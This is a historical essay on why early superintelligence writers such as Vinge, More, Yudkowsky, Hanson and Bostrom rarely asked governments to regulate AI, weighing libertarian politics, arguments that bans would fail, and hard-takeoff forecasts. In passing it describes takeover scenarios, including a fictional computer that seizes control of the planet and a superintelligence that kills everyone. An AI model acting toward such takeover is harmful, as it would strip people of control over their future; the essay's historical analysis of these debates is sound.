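# Why early thinkers about superintelligence did not ask governments to act

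## Who the early discussants were and what "absent" means

The fear that machines might outdo their makers, and perhaps replace them, goes back at least to the 1860s. In the early 1990s, a small circle of science-fiction authors, programmers, philosophers and economists began writing about it regularly and arguing about it over the internet. By 2005 they had created a research institute in California, a centre at Oxford University and much of the vocabulary still used for the subject. Several of them thought the human race might not survive superintelligence, and expected it within their own lifetimes. Hardly any of them asked a government to act. Many of the same people now campaign for laws, treaties and bans, which makes it harder to understand why so few of them did so earlier.

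### The people and their mailing lists

Much of the discussion started from a talk that Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, gave in March 1993. Vinge (1993), in *Technological Singularity*, expected people to create greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years, and would be surprised to see it before 2005 or after 2030. He thought it might come from computers that "wake up", from large networks that do so together with their users, from close links between people and machines, or from biology. He named human extinction as one possible result. NASA, a government agency, helped sponsor the symposium where he spoke, but Vinge did not ask it for a law.

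A receptive audience was already forming in California. Max More, a philosopher who had moved there from Britain, started the magazine *Extropy* with Tom Morrow in 1988 and the Extropy Institute in 1992, according to Bostrom's *A History of Transhumanist Thought* (2005). More wrote the first modern definition of transhumanism, the view that people should use technology to go beyond present human limits, and followers of his version called themselves Extropians. They leaned libertarian, favouring very little government. More insisted, though, that his Extropian Principles had never made this a defining idea, and Bostrom apologised to him for having written otherwise in *Re: History of Transhumanism and Extropy* (1997).

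The Extropians' mailing list, which opened in 1991, probably mattered more than the magazine. Subscribers discussed life extension, freezing the dead, nanotechnology (building things atom by atom), politics and AI. The archive of the list's first decade or so holds around 130,000 messages from about 2,000 people.

Robin Hanson was one of the regulars. He had worked on AI for Lockheed and NASA before he became an economist, and in 1998 he invited 34 people to comment on Vinge's talk. 13 of them did. Nick Bostrom, a Swedish philosopher, joined the list in the mid-1990s. In 1998 he and the British philosopher David Pearce founded the World Transhumanist Association. They meant it for transhumanists of all political views and hoped to make it respectable in universities. It had about 3,000 members by 2005, the year Bostrom became founding director of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute.

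Eliezer Yudkowsky was seventeen when he put his essay "Staring into the Singularity" on the web in November 1996. In April 1999 he started a mailing list, the Singularitarians. People had complained that the Extropians talked too little about what to do now, and that none of those talking had the means to do it. In *LIST: Singularitarians*, Yudkowsky (1999) promised a practical list for those who wanted to bring the Singularity about "as fast as possible". He hoped to attract "Internet tycoons or science-fiction authors or AI researchers" and offered membership to people with "time, brains, influence, or money", but did not mention officials.

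Yudkowsky opened another list, SL4, in February 2000. The name stands for "Shock Level Four", the top of a scale he had drawn up for how startling an idea about the future is. In *SL4 chat on Sat 5:30PM EST*, he told prospective visitors that the list usually preferred advanced topics to going over the basics.

That May, Yudkowsky, Brian Atkins and Sabine Stoeckel discussed starting an organisation while at a gathering of the Foresight Institute, which Eric Drexler and Christine Peterson had set up to prepare the world for nanotechnology. They founded the nonprofit Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence on 27 July 2000, according to Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, when Yudkowsky was twenty. On its tax form they gave its purpose as "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence", so they meant to build such an AI themselves. The institute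 moved from the Atlanta area to the San Francisco Bay Area in February 2005 and has been called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI, since 2013.

### What they meant by their words

Superintelligence means a mind that far exceeds the best human minds at nearly every intellectual task. In 1965 the British statistician I. J. Good gave the reason for expecting one to arrive suddenly, in a passage that both Vinge and Bostrom quote. If engineers build a machine that is better than any person at all intellectual work, it will also be better at designing machines. It can then design a better machine, which can design a better one still, and people need to design only the first. Good called this an "intelligence explosion". The singularity, in Vinge's sense, is the point at which minds greater than human drive progress and earlier forecasts stop being useful.

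Yudkowsky coined the term seed AI for the starting point of such a loop. *Re: seed AI* (Yudkowsky, 1999) defines it as an AI that understands its own source code and can rewrite it. Eurisko, an existing program by the computer scientist Douglas Lenat, gives a rough idea of what Yudkowsky had in mind. It consisted almost entirely of rules of thumb, some of which worked on other rules. For example, one rule changed another's advice from investigating extreme cases to investigating cases *close* to the extremes. When a change produced a rule that crashed, Eurisko discarded that rule and carried on. *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) calls Eurisko in a sense the first attempt at a seed AI, but one that fell far short because it had no general intelligence.

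How fast the loop would run is a separate question, and the answer depends heavily on whether each improvement speeds up the next. If every redesign takes a year, people have decades in which to watch, argue and legislate. If the first takes a year and each later one takes half as long as the one before, the whole endless series fits inside two years (1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 2), and every redesign after the tenth falls within the final day. This example is simplified, because hardware takes time to build and may run into physical limits.

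The circle called the fast case a hard takeoff, which Yudkowsky's glossary defines as a climb from human level or below to vastly superhuman ability in "days or hours". A soft takeoff takes years or decades. Yudkowsky thought a hard takeoff most likely, while Hanson expected something more gradual. The LessWrong Wiki's *AI takeoff* page lists reasons for Yudkowsky's view, including that large resources may lie unused until an AI exploits them, and that the small genetic difference between chimpanzees and people suggests a slight change in design can greatly change ability. The disagreement matters for politics because no parliament can act in time once a hard takeoff has begun, so it would have to pass any law beforehand, on the strength of an argument and without an accident as evidence.

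Friendly AI is Yudkowsky's name for an AI whose design makes it reliably benefit people and keep doing so as it improves itself. He excluded solutions that depend on limiting the AI's intelligence or feeding it false information, because he thought they would fail in the long run.

### Earlier writers and the state

The circle inherited an older literature. Luke Muehlhauser, who took over the Singularity Institute in 2011, collected much of it in a timeline of ideas up to 1993, published under the name lukeprog (2012) in *AI Risk & Opportunity*. Governments appear there mostly as builders. In Dennis Feltham Jones's novel *Colossus* (1966), the United States and the Soviet Union race to develop superintelligent computers, and one of the machines takes control of the planet. The same year, C. Maxwell Cade argued that a state would get poor advice from its machine if it restricted the machine's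 information, and would surrender control of the nation if it didn't. Cade argued that each state would go ahead anyway, because otherwise a rival that had done so would dominate it.

Samuel Butler urged people in 1863 to destroy every machine, but he addressed "the well-wisher of his species", not a legislature. Good came nearest to proposing an institution when he called in 1970 for an association to consider the implications of ultraintelligent machines. He hoped that people would have discussed the safeguards thoroughly by 1980. The roboticist Hans Moravec wrote in 1988 that intelligent machines threaten human existence and that humanity had very little choice but to go ahead. No entry in Muehlhauser's timeline records a call for regulation, but he describes the timeline as incomplete and chose ideas for their novelty, so he may well have left out an unoriginal call for a law.

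### Three things that "absent" can mean

The claim that government action was absent from these discussions could mean that nobody talked about it, that people talked about it and decided against it, or that somebody asked for it and governments did not respond. The record contains examples of all three, in very unequal amounts.

Some forums can fairly be called silent on government action. Yudkowsky barred from the Singularitarians list any discussion of whether a future is desirable in principle, along with every question that did not reflect "an immediate choice in achieving a reachable goal". On the Extropians list, by his account, people did debate policy, but policy "in the remote future". We cannot prove that nobody raised the matter, because the early Extropians list was for paying members, its rules forbade copying messages to outsiders, and no one archived the first years. A subscriber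 named Harvey Newstrom explained this in an exchange where Yudkowsky (1999), in *Re: Nextropians*, compared the loss to the burning of the library of Alexandria. The archive now open to readers begins in 1996.

The evidence that some early thinkers considered government action and then rejected it is much firmer, because it is in print. Vinge imagined all the world's governments in "deadly fear" of the Singularity and concluded that competition would still drive the work forward. In 2001 Yudkowsky spent several pages on the subject. His headings put a minus sign beside both regulation and relinquishment, which was the proposal by Bill Joy of Sun Microsystems that humanity give up developing certain dangerous technologies. The only policy he marked with a plus was "selective support", which meant favouring safer lines of work.

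Some early discussants did make requests. Joy appealed to humanity at large in *Wired* magazine in 2000, and Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, explicitly asked for regulation. No government took up either proposal, but that doesn't show that any government refused, because officials may never have heard these published appeals.

In April 1999 Yudkowsky wanted the Singularity as soon as possible. He expected it to be a rescue, which largely explains why he did not ask for protection from it. Timelines dates his realisation that a superintelligence would not necessarily follow human morality to between 2000 and 2003. His rejection of regulation in June 2001 is harder to explain, because by then he was writing that the future of humanity was at stake.

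### Five explanations, and what would count against them

One explanation is that the members of the circle distrusted government before they thought about AI, and carried that distrust over. Yudkowsky, for example, was signing his emails "Voting for Libertarians" in 1999. If this explanation is right, they should have opposed state control of other technologies just as firmly, and the few who asked for regulation should not have been libertarians. Those who later changed their minds about AI law should also have come to distrust government less in general. A libertarian who now wants an AI treaty but has kept all his other opinions would be evidence against this explanation.

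A person can also think well of governments but believe that no law could stop or control superintelligence. If this explains why early thinkers did not ask governments to act, they should have written a lot about rival states, secret projects and the difficulty of inspection, and fairly little about liberty. People on the left of the movement should have reached the same conclusion as the Extropians. People should also change their minds once someone finds something inspectors can count, such as large stocks of specialised chips. The explanation would be weaker if the early writers had dismissed enforceable proposals without examining them.

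Or perhaps they preferred to have a small private team build a safe superintelligence before anyone else built a dangerous one. People with this plan would look for donors and programmers. They would see regulation as a threat to their own project and a weak check on others, and would turn to governments once they stopped believing they could finish first. This explanation would be weaker if people with no project to protect, such as Vinge and Hanson, were just as silent.

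One possible explanation is that officials would not have listened during the AI winter, the period of low funding and low confidence in the field that began in the late 1980s. If so, people of all political opinions should have started asking governments to act at about the same time, when AI visibly started to work. The early record should also contain approaches to officials that met with indifference, or remarks that an approach would be pointless. Evidence that governments of the 1990s seriously considered equally speculative dangers would weaken this explanation.

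The remaining explanation is that the community was too small, poor and obscure to lobby anyone. If so, its members should not have lobbied even for things they wanted, such as research money, and they should have called for laws more often as they gained donations, salaried staff and university posts. This explanation would be weaker if other groups of the same size did get a hearing, or if some members had the standing to approach a government and chose not to.

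Several of these explanations can be true together, and much of the evidence will fit more than one. The AI winter and the smallness of the community explain why nobody would have listened, but not whether anyone wanted to speak. A written case against regulation is therefore hard to explain by either of them alone, since someone who merely expected officials to ignore him had no need to argue that they would do harm. Timing can also help separate the explanations. Money began to reach the Singularity Institute in the winter of 2005 to 2006, when the PayPal co-founder Peter Thiel matched $100,000 of donations. This was years before AI impressed many officials, and longer still before the institute's leaders despaired of solving the technical problem in time. If lack of money had been the main obstacle, appeals to government should have followed soon after Thiel's donation.

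## Libertarian distrust of government

Max More and his fellow Extropians had a theory of why governments fail before they had much to say about the dangers of AI. They thought officials should not control medicines, email or the genes of people's children. People who believed that were unlikely to ask the same officials to take charge of superintelligence. On this explanation, the Extropians' silence about AI was part of a much wider opposition to government control.

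### Order without planners

In *Order Without Orderers*, More (1991) built the theory on the work of the Austrian economist Friedrich Hayek. A spontaneous order is a pattern that nobody designs, such as a language, an ecosystem or a market. It forms because many separate parts follow the same rules, and in a market those rules are property rights.

A planner who wanted to replace the market would need to know what billions of people want and what each of them can do. People cannot put much of this knowledge into words. A good shopkeeper, for example, may be unable to explain to an official how she handles her customers. Official statistics are also out of date by the time they are published. Prices give each person the information they need, so nobody has to understand the whole economy.

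More then applied this to technology, arguing that if governments could not plan industry, they would do no better at planning how people change their own bodies and minds. He wanted to abolish the laws on experimenting with transformative technologies, and suggested starting with the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which licenses medicines. He blamed its restrictions for many thousands of early deaths a year. He did want some things from the law, including a constitutional right to modify oneself and the same protection for email as for paper post.

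The theory applies less well to AI than to price controls, because forbidding one kind of project takes far less knowledge than running an economy. More's free market also dealt with harm mainly through restitution, in which people who injure others pay them afterwards, but nobody can pay restitution for human extinction. More's essay does not address that case, and treats AI as something that market-like methods would help people build.

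### How the Extropian Principles changed

More turned the theory into a creed, *The Extropian Principles*, which he revised several times. In version 2.6, which he posted to the mailing list in July 1996, he made spontaneous order one of five principles and wrote that humanity was evolving away from "tribalism, feudalism, authoritarianism, and democracy" towards a system of widely shared power (More, 1996). He called coercion unacceptable even for the supposed good of everyone. He wrote that Extropians would resist people who used "the institutionalized coercion of the State" to decide which experiments on oneself were safe. He also condemned the kind of environmentalism that "hallucinates catastrophe".

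A member who wanted a law against dangerous AI would therefore have had to predict doom and demand state coercion in front of this audience, and More had written against both. Strictly speaking, though, the creed did not rule out such a law. The passage on safety deals with risks that people take with their own bodies, whereas someone who builds a superintelligence also endangers everyone else. More also favoured "careful and cautious development of powerful technologies", without saying who should ensure it.

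More was already unhappy with spontaneous order as a principle. In August 1996 he told the list that he would remove it, because most people didn't understand the term and some might think Extropians liked everything that arises spontaneously. That September he was thinking of replacing it with "Self-Ownership", which still included free markets. In October 1998 he wrote that markets were usually the best way to organise things, but that he no longer wanted to make them essential. He would accept even a society without money if it worked and left people free to experiment, but not "a Stalinist transhumanism".

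Ten days later, More (1998) announced in *Extropian Principles 3.0* that a principle called "Open Society" had replaced spontaneous order. The changes of wording were small, but they all softened the opposition to government. In version 2.6, Extropians were "skeptical of political solutions". In *The Extropian Principles*, More (1998) made them skeptical only of "coercive political solutions", dropped the State from the sentence about safety, and left out the hallucinated catastrophes. He now favoured the rule of law, along with whatever laws and policies seemed most likely to keep society open and progressing. In *Principles of Extropy*, More (2003) changed "skeptical" to "leery".

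The recommended reading changed less. In both 1996 and 1998 the first ten books included Ayn Rand's novel *Atlas Shrugged*, in which the most productive people go on strike against an overbearing state, and David Friedman's *The Machinery of Freedom*, which argues that private firms could supply even law and policing. Hayek's *The Constitution of Liberty* joined the list in 1998, when the principle based on his work disappeared. Both lists also recommended "The Ungoverned", a story by Vernor Vinge set in a future Kansas without a government. Vinge had no AI project to protect, but he was not politically neutral.

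If More's wording had stopped people from asking for AI laws, they should have started asking after October 1998, but few, if any, did. This is only a weak test, because the members seem to have changed much less than the document did.

### How many of them were libertarians

The best figures come from James Hughes, a critic who wanted governments to regulate new technologies. He taught public policy at Trinity College in Connecticut and was secretary of the World Transhumanist Association. *The Politics of Transhumanism* (Hughes, 2002) reports a poll of the Extropians' mailing list from February and March 2002, but not how many people answered. Of those who did, 56% called themselves libertarians or anarchists, 18% liberals or leftists, 7% apolitical, and 5% conservatives or moderates. Another 15% had alternative political ideas, most of which Hughes thought also involved a minimal state.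 More than 80% of respondents were men, and more than half were under 30.

Libertarians were a clear majority of the list, but far from all of it. If 18% of the roughly 2,000 people who wrote to it were liberals or leftists, then about 360 had no objection in principle to regulation, yet very few of them asked for any. The 18% figure is rough because the poll took whoever chose to answer, but it would have to be badly wrong for libertarianism alone to explain why so few people on the list asked for regulation.

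Later surveys of a wider public found a mix of political views. Members of the World Transhumanist Association surveyed in the mid-2000s ranged from libertarians and conservatives to communists. In July 2012 the Terasem Movement, a transhumanist organisation, surveyed 818 people. The Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), a think tank that Hughes helped to found, reported that they were alike in almost everything except politics. No political group had an overwhelming majority, though libertarians and anarchists formed a large and outspoken contingent. In 2013 IEET surveyed its own audience, and 48% of the more than 400 respondents described themselves as "technoprogressive", a label that its supporters had defined in opposition to libertarian transhumanism. The surveys covered different groups of people, so they do not show that anybody changed their mind.

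Hughes suggested another way politics could have kept people quiet. He thought the Singularity appealed to libertarians because it would arrive without collective action. His example was the roboticist Hans Moravec, who sat on the Extropy Institute's board. Asked what robots would mean for society, Moravec replied that it hardly mattered what people did, since they would be "left behind like the second stage of a rocket". IEET's *Transhumanism, Technoprogressivism and Singularitarianism* similarly accuses later libertarians such as Peter Thiel of dismissing inequality and global warming because they expect the Singularity to solve everything. This may well describe Moravec, but it doesn't describe the rest of the list very well, because members cared a great deal about policy whenever a law threatened something they used.

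### The laws they had in mind

*Cybernetic Utopias*, a reading from the University of Southern California (USC), describes a broader belief in the 1990s that computer networks would free people if governments left them alone. In 1996 John Perry Barlow, who helped found the Electronic Frontier Foundation, told the governments of the world that they had "no sovereignty" in cyberspace. He was replying to the Communications Decency Act, a law that tried to regulate online speech in the United States. The Clinton administration then adopted a hands-off policy towards internet commerce, so the Extropians' distrust of regulation, though extreme, was not far from official policy on this subject.

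Encryption mattered to them more directly, because the US government restricted the export of strong encryption for most of the decade. In *The Tomorrow People*, McClellan (1995) describes meeting Romana Machado, an Extropian who worked at Apple and had released Stego, a free program for hiding private messages inside other data. In the same article, More proposed private ownership of the air and the oceans to cure pollution, and accused environmental campaigners of exaggerating doom for their own purposes.

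The encryption rules came up again in September 1999, in an argument about whether governments should ban dangerous technologies. One list member, Edwin Evans, had said he would not object to a ban on nanotechnology. Another, who signed himself den Otter, had written that people should monitor AI research and curb it "if necessary". Yudkowsky (1999), in *Principle of Nonsuppression*, replied that frightening politicians about one of these technologies would draw their attention to the others. Anyone who pushed for a "Nanotechnology Suppression Act" would get a "Comprehensive Ultratechnology Regulation Bill". He added that if den Otter's side got AI regulated, he might have to push for rules on nanotechnology, and then only criminals and renegade states would have either technology.

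Den Otter thought a ban was unlikely because there was too much money in the technology. Yudkowsky replied sarcastically, citing strong encryption, which governments had restricted despite the money in it.

Yudkowsky was voting for Libertarians at the time, but a strict libertarian would not have made his argument. When den Otter said that limiting the spread of nuclear weapons had been a great idea, Yudkowsky agreed. He objected to suppressing *research* but was "fully in favor" of suppressing proliferation. He said that if the nanotechnology company Zyvex succeeded first, it should conquer the world at once to stop anyone else from following. A subscriber named Mark replied that control freaks like these two frightened him more than anything else about the future. Den Otter wanted to restrain AI more than anyone else in the exchange did, but even he wasn't relying on the state. He said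 that curbing AI need not involve a government ban, and that people could always evade the law.

Reactions to a copyright bill show this distrust most clearly. In September 2001 members of the Extropians' mailing list learned that Senator Ernest Hollings of South Carolina was planning a Security Systems Standards and Certification Act (SSSCA), which would require new computers and programs to include approved copy protection. *Will the SSSCA outlaw Squeak?* (Konz 2001), a message to a programmers' mailing list, concluded from the draft bill that even giving away the free programming system Squeak would become illegal. On the Extropians' list, the writer Charlie Stross warned that writing an unapproved device driver would be a crime. Stross, who had trained as a pharmacist and hated it, also feared that the government would license programmers as it licensed pharmacists.

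Greg Burch, the Extropy Institute's vice-president, wanted to lobby against the bill. He thought Congress was divided enough for programmers, civil liberties groups and smaller software companies to stop it if they worked together. Samantha Atkins called for marches in Washington and mass letters and phone calls to Congress, and told the others that a garage invention would not save them. Some members had less faith in politics. Mike Lorrey preferred to move 20,000 libertarians to one small state and perhaps secede, while Eugene Leitl saw no political basis for activism by programmers. Yudkowsky expected the threatened file-sharing software to move abroad or go underground. Hollings introduced a version of the bill under another name in 2002, and Congress never passed it.

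Extropians were willing to approach government despite distrusting it. Within days of hearing about a draft bill, Burch and Atkins were ready to tell Congress to leave computers alone. Natasha Vita-More, an artist and More's wife, had announced a political group that year called the Progress Action Coalition. Hughes reports that she meant it to defend new technologies against opponents from Bill Joy to Greenpeace, though he saw no sign that it was more than a press release. These efforts are the best evidence for the political explanation, because they show that Extropians knew how lobbying worked and had strong views about which laws were worth the trouble, and they did not think a law to restrain AI was worth it.

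Those who wanted the Singularity to happen also had reason not to warn the public about it, since a campaign would only have recruited opponents. Molloy (2001), in *Protecting The Singularity*, pointed out that very few people had heard of the Singularity, and expected opposition to grow as more people learned of it.

Yudkowsky's own reasons were more practical and did not depend on libertarian views. In October 2001 another member proposed building a political movement, and Yudkowsky replied that such movements need billions of dollars, a core of lifelong activists and about a generation of preparation. He asked readers to imagine that everything they did had to be finished by 2008 to be of any use. He argued that a research project also needed serious money and serious people, but not the support of a majority of the country.

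### Hanson and Bostrom

Yudkowsky believed in a hard takeoff, so it is hard to separate his politics from his forecast. Robin Hanson is a more useful example because he expected gradual change throughout the economy, and so had no reason to think every law would arrive too late. McClellan described him in 1995 as the chief thinker in the Extropians' magazine.

Hanson was willing to offer governments advice. More's 1991 essay describes Hanson's plan for a market in bets on scientific and technical questions, whose odds officials could use when they set policy. But Hanson didn't want governments to hold technology back. In *If Uploads Come First*, which *Extropy* published in 1994, he imagined people copying their minds into computers. The copies multiply quickly and wages fall, while total wealth rises. He concluded that everyone could do better by accepting the copies, or at worst taxing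 them, than by trying to delay or segregate them.

He and Yudkowsky later argued at length over how suddenly AI would advance, and MIRI published the exchange as a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). Hanson still held his position when AI became a political subject. In April 2023, weeks after an open letter called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems, he argued in the magazine *Quillette* that a moratorium would be a mistake. That year he also proposed "foom liability" (foom is slang for a hard takeoff). Courts would make the owners of an AI pay for the harm it did, and pay more the closer the accident came to a hard takeoff.

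This is essentially More's 1991 idea of restitution, with a partial answer to the problem of extinction. Courts could punish near misses heavily enough that owners would try to avoid causing extinction, though this works only if near misses happen first. Hanson did not oppose every use of the state, since a government would have to enforce this rule. But he preferred making people pay for damage to requiring them to get permission.

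Hanson opposed regulating AI for almost thirty years without believing in a hard takeoff. His politics may have been the reason, but he also expected slow change, and a person who expects slow change can sensibly leave problems until they are visible, whatever he thinks of government. Since his forecast and his politics both supported the same position, we can't tell from his record alone which mattered more.

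Nick Bostrom is the main problem for the political explanation. He knew the Extropians well, and More thanked him for comments on drafts of the 1998 Principles. But the founding documents of his World Transhumanist Association are not libertarian. Hughes credits Bostrom, the Swedish transhumanist Anders Sandberg, the feminist Kathryn Aegis and the philosopher David Pearce with the most influence on these documents. The association's FAQ accepts higher taxes and free public services as a remedy if new technologies make inequality intolerable, and it favours extending the rule of law between nations. The association's Transhumanist Declaration warns that a disaster or war involving advanced technologies could make intelligent life extinct.

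These people could imagine extinction and did not object to taxes or international law, but they still declared that humanity would do better by being open to new technology than by trying to ban it. Hughes, who approved of these documents, noted that they gave transhumanists a duty to help shape public policy against catastrophes. Yet Bostrom wrote little about regulating AI before 2006, and his main doubt about bans was whether they could work. Years of argument with libertarians may have taught him which proposals were not worth making, but nothing he wrote at the time confirms this, and such an influence would be much weaker than this explanation requires.

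### The same people in 2026

On 9 January 2026 More, Vita-More, Sandberg and Yudkowsky met online to debate AI, about thirty years after they had started arguing on the same mailing list. Mindplex's *An extropian festival* (2026) describes the event, and its writer puts himself in the "hardline pro-AI camp". More stressed the danger of *not* using artificial general intelligence, meaning AI as capable as people in all areas. He argued that everyone alive is dying of old age and that such an AI could help.

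In 1991 Max More counted the people who died because the FDA kept medicines from them. In 2004 he proposed a "Proactionary Principle", which places the burden of proof on people who want to restrict a technology and requires them to count the benefits that everyone would lose. He has since counted the people who would die while waiting for AI. Mindplex does not report what he thinks of any particular AI law, but he has weighed the question in much the same way for 35 years.

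Yudkowsky wanted a global treaty, with the United States and China prepared to bomb data centres in countries that broke it. He would consider it a success if humanity survived, even if that took a conventional war. Others at the event preferred several layers of imperfect safeguards, and defences such as vaccines against engineered diseases.

Four old friends are too few to generalise from, and the organisers presumably chose them because they would disagree. But More and Yudkowsky are worth comparing because both came out of the same libertarian circle and only Yudkowsky now asks for state force. He says his view of the technology has changed. Nobody can inspect the inner workings of today's AI systems, and he thinks a superintelligence built in the same way would kill everyone. More has never been that pessimistic. Yudkowsky may also have found coercion easier to accept, as he had never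 objected to it as deeply as More did. In 1999 he was already prepared to let a nanotechnology company conquer the world.

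## The belief that no law could stop or control superintelligence

Someone who trusted government completely could still have thought it useless against superintelligence. Vernor Vinge made that case in 1993, and Yudkowsky made it at greater length in 2001. Both thought that a ban would only change who built the machine, and Yudkowsky added that milder rules would probably make it more dangerous. Their arguments had little to do with liberty. Yudkowsky spent several pages on committees, courts and rogue states, but only a couple of sentences on the principle that a bright idea doesn't entitle anyone to power over others.

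### Competition between states

Vinge took his example of a law from science fiction. In Frank Herbert's novel *Dune*, people have outlawed any machine that imitates the human mind. Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, the text he wrote for the NASA symposium, argued that real laws or customs of this sort would fail. His reasoning comes to four steps:

1. Every advance in automation gives its owner an economic, military or even artistic advantage.
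2. A country that forbids an advance gives up that advantage to countries that allow it.
3. Somebody will therefore carry on, even if every government is afraid.
4. So a ban affects who builds a superintelligence first, but cannot prevent it.

He used the same reasoning against safety rules built into the machine. Rules strict enough to work would leave it less capable than a machine without them, so competitors would choose the more dangerous machine. This argument counts against moderate laws as well as bans, because a company that obeyed would fall behind one that didn't.

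Vinge asserted the third step more than he argued for it, and whether it holds depends on what rivals will do. Suppose a government thinks a superintelligence has an even chance of killing everyone, whoever builds it. The government scores extinction at −10, a safe superintelligence of its own at +1, a rival's safe superintelligence at −1, and a world without any at 0. If the rival will go ahead regardless, building first scores ½ × 1 + ½ × (−10) = −4.5 on average, while holding back scores ½ × (−1) + ½ × (−10) = −5.5. The government therefore builds, and would do so at any risk short of certain death, because it faces the same risk either way. But if the rival will stop when it stops, holding back scores 0 and building still scores −4.5, so a government this worried about extinction holds back.

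Vinge was therefore right that fear makes no difference when a rival is sure to continue, but it matters a great deal when the rival might stop, and each government then needs some way to check on the other. Vinge did not discuss inspection in that passage, although American and Soviet inspectors had already visited each other's missile sites under a treaty signed in 1987. He could have replied that a missile is much easier to find than a computer program. *What if we just didn't build AGI*, a much later forum post, objects that some people still take the arrival of such machines for granted, and argues that not building them is an obvious answer, though not an easy one.

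Vinge thought people could influence how the Singularity began. In 2005 he recommended "intelligence amplification", using computers to make people cleverer, so that researchers might keep up with events. But in *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005, September 2005*, Vinge (2005) still thought there were very good arguments that banning research was futile. He thought nobody could ban secret military work on amplification either, so he wanted much more of the work to be public.

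### Why Yudkowsky expected regulation to backfire

Yudkowsky came to policy near the end of *Creating Friendly AI*, after some two hundred pages on how to design one. He opened by rejecting the idea that Congress should pass his own text into law. His argument against regulation runs roughly as follows:

1. The most advanced projects will have the brightest researchers, who are the people most likely to solve the problems of Friendly AI. This is the protection that already exists.
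2. A committee, or Congress, would impose whatever guidelines it found most plausible.
3. Those would resemble Isaac Asimov's Laws of Robotics, the built-in rules that robots in his stories must obey.
4. If legislators did somehow choose a correct theory, no court could tell whether a programmer had followed it.
5. Giving one theory official backing would slow down the search for a better one, as political influence replaced open argument.
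6. So any regulations that Congress adopted would probably be "completely unworkable".

The third step depends on Yudkowsky's idea of a safe design. He wanted an AI to treat its goals as a possibly mistaken account of what "Friendliness" means, so that programmers could correct anything they had described badly. Everyone who proposed a compulsory feature to him wanted something "unbreakable" or "nonremovable". An official with that attitude would see an AI's ability to revise its goals as a loophole and order the programmers to close it, which would make any mistake in the original wording permanent.

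For the fourth step, Yudkowsky compared AI with nanotechnology. The Foresight Institute had recommended that a self-replicating device encrypt its own blueprint, so that any copying error would scramble it. An inspector can check this fairly easily. But a Friendly AI also depends on whether its programmers are honest with themselves about why they tell it what they do, and no inspector can check that. Yudkowsky thought a law requiring Friendly AI would be like a law requiring modular code, which is code divided into well-separated parts. A programmer who didn't understand the idea would write code that only looked modular.

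Yudkowsky concluded that no law could both guarantee a Friendly AI if obeyed and allow a court to verify objectively that people had obeyed it. This is probably true, but it's a very high standard. Cities find fire regulations worth having even though they don't guarantee that a building won't burn down. Extinction is different because nobody gets a second try, but that also makes a small reduction in risk worth more. When Yudkowsky wrote, a rule that cut the chance of extinction from 20% to 15% would have saved, on average, 300 million of the six billion people then alive.

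Yudkowsky did consider partial benefits in one passage, about a review board of eminent scientists. He thought the board would do some good as long as it was more competent than at least one leading project, even if it understood the subject less well than the average researcher. But he expected the chaos it would cause by forcing its ideas on all the other projects to do more harm. He was probably guessing, since no such board existed, but he was at least weighing harm against benefit, and a better board could change the answer.

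The first step looks weakest today, because people clever enough to make an AI safe may not be willing to delay a project to do it. Yudkowsky also knew that the step depended on talent mattering more than funding. If funding mattered more, he wrote, safety would depend on how widely AI researchers had accepted a workable theory. He added that with enough computing power, a project that ignored Friendliness would overtake those that worked on it, so humanity might survive if there were ten leading projects but not if there were a hundred.

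That last remark suggests a kind of law he did not examine, one that limits the number of AI projects or licenses a few and closes the rest. A government would not need a theory of Friendliness to write such a law, and a court could check compliance by counting projects. Most of his objections to regulation apply to rules about *how* to build an AI but not to rules about *who* may build one.

In *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI* (2003), Bill Hibbard, the computer scientist who wanted regulation, called it a fundamental error to overlook the political process. When Yudkowsky challenged him to name one enforceable regulation that would help, Hibbard replied that unregulated AI would very probably be unsafe, and that he did not have all the answers about how to regulate it.

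### Relinquishment and the lone builder

Yudkowsky gave a separate argument against Bill Joy's relinquishment. He pointed out that Joy kept writing "we". If "we" could decide not to develop AI, "we" could also end world hunger, and far more easily. At most, he thought, the United States and most other countries might adopt a policy against AI, and then:

1. Computers would go on getting cheaper, because the ban would hardly slow them down.
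2. More computing power makes AI easier to build, so builders would need less ingenuity every year.
3. AI would come within reach of states that ignored the ban, then of factions, then of "a lone hacker in a basement", and in the end might appear by accident.
4. These builders would probably care less about Friendliness, and the ban would have crippled the open research that could have taught them about it.

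In March 2001, Yudkowsky estimated that a single chip could perform about a billion operations a second, and that this speed was doubling every couple of years. If an AI had needed a $1 billion machine that year, and the price of computing halved every two years, the same computing power would cost about $31 million in 2011, $1 million in 2021 and $30,000 in 2031. A government could afford it in 2001, a rich sect or criminal gang in 2011, and one determined person by 2031.

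On these figures, a ban would also have kept AI away from lone hackers for about thirty years. Yudkowsky saw little value in such a delay, because faster computers lower the ability needed to build an AI but not the ability needed to make it Friendly. He thought anyone brilliant enough to build an AI in 2001 would probably be brilliant enough to make it safe, whereas less able people would later be able to build one but fail to make it safe. He therefore wanted Friendly AI to arrive as soon as possible after AI became feasible.

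A law that slowed down *computers*, by contrast, would help by Yudkowsky's own reasoning, because building an AI would stay difficult while safety researchers carried on with their work. He gave this possibility two sentences, saying that before anyone claimed they could halt progress in computing, he would like to see them rid the world of nuclear weapons or turn the United Nations into a liberal democracy. But in 1999 he had favoured limiting the spread of nuclear weapons, and governments have had some success at that without abolishing them. His better point was that nuclear weapons have few or no civilian uses. Because computers have a vast number, nobody in 2001 could have slowed down the ones that might run an AI without slowing down everyone else's.

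In April 2001 Eugene Leitl, who feared AI but did not want a permanent ban, asked people on the Extropians' list to "just hold the horses until we're ready". Yudkowsky disagreed. He supposed that going ahead carried a 20% risk of extinction, while an attempt at relinquishment had a 1% chance of removing the risk and a 99% chance of driving the work underground, where the risk would be 60%. The attempt would then carry a total risk of 0.99 × 60% = 59.4%, almost three times the risk of going ahead. He thought people chose relinquishment anyway because they could not bear to accept any risk of extinction.

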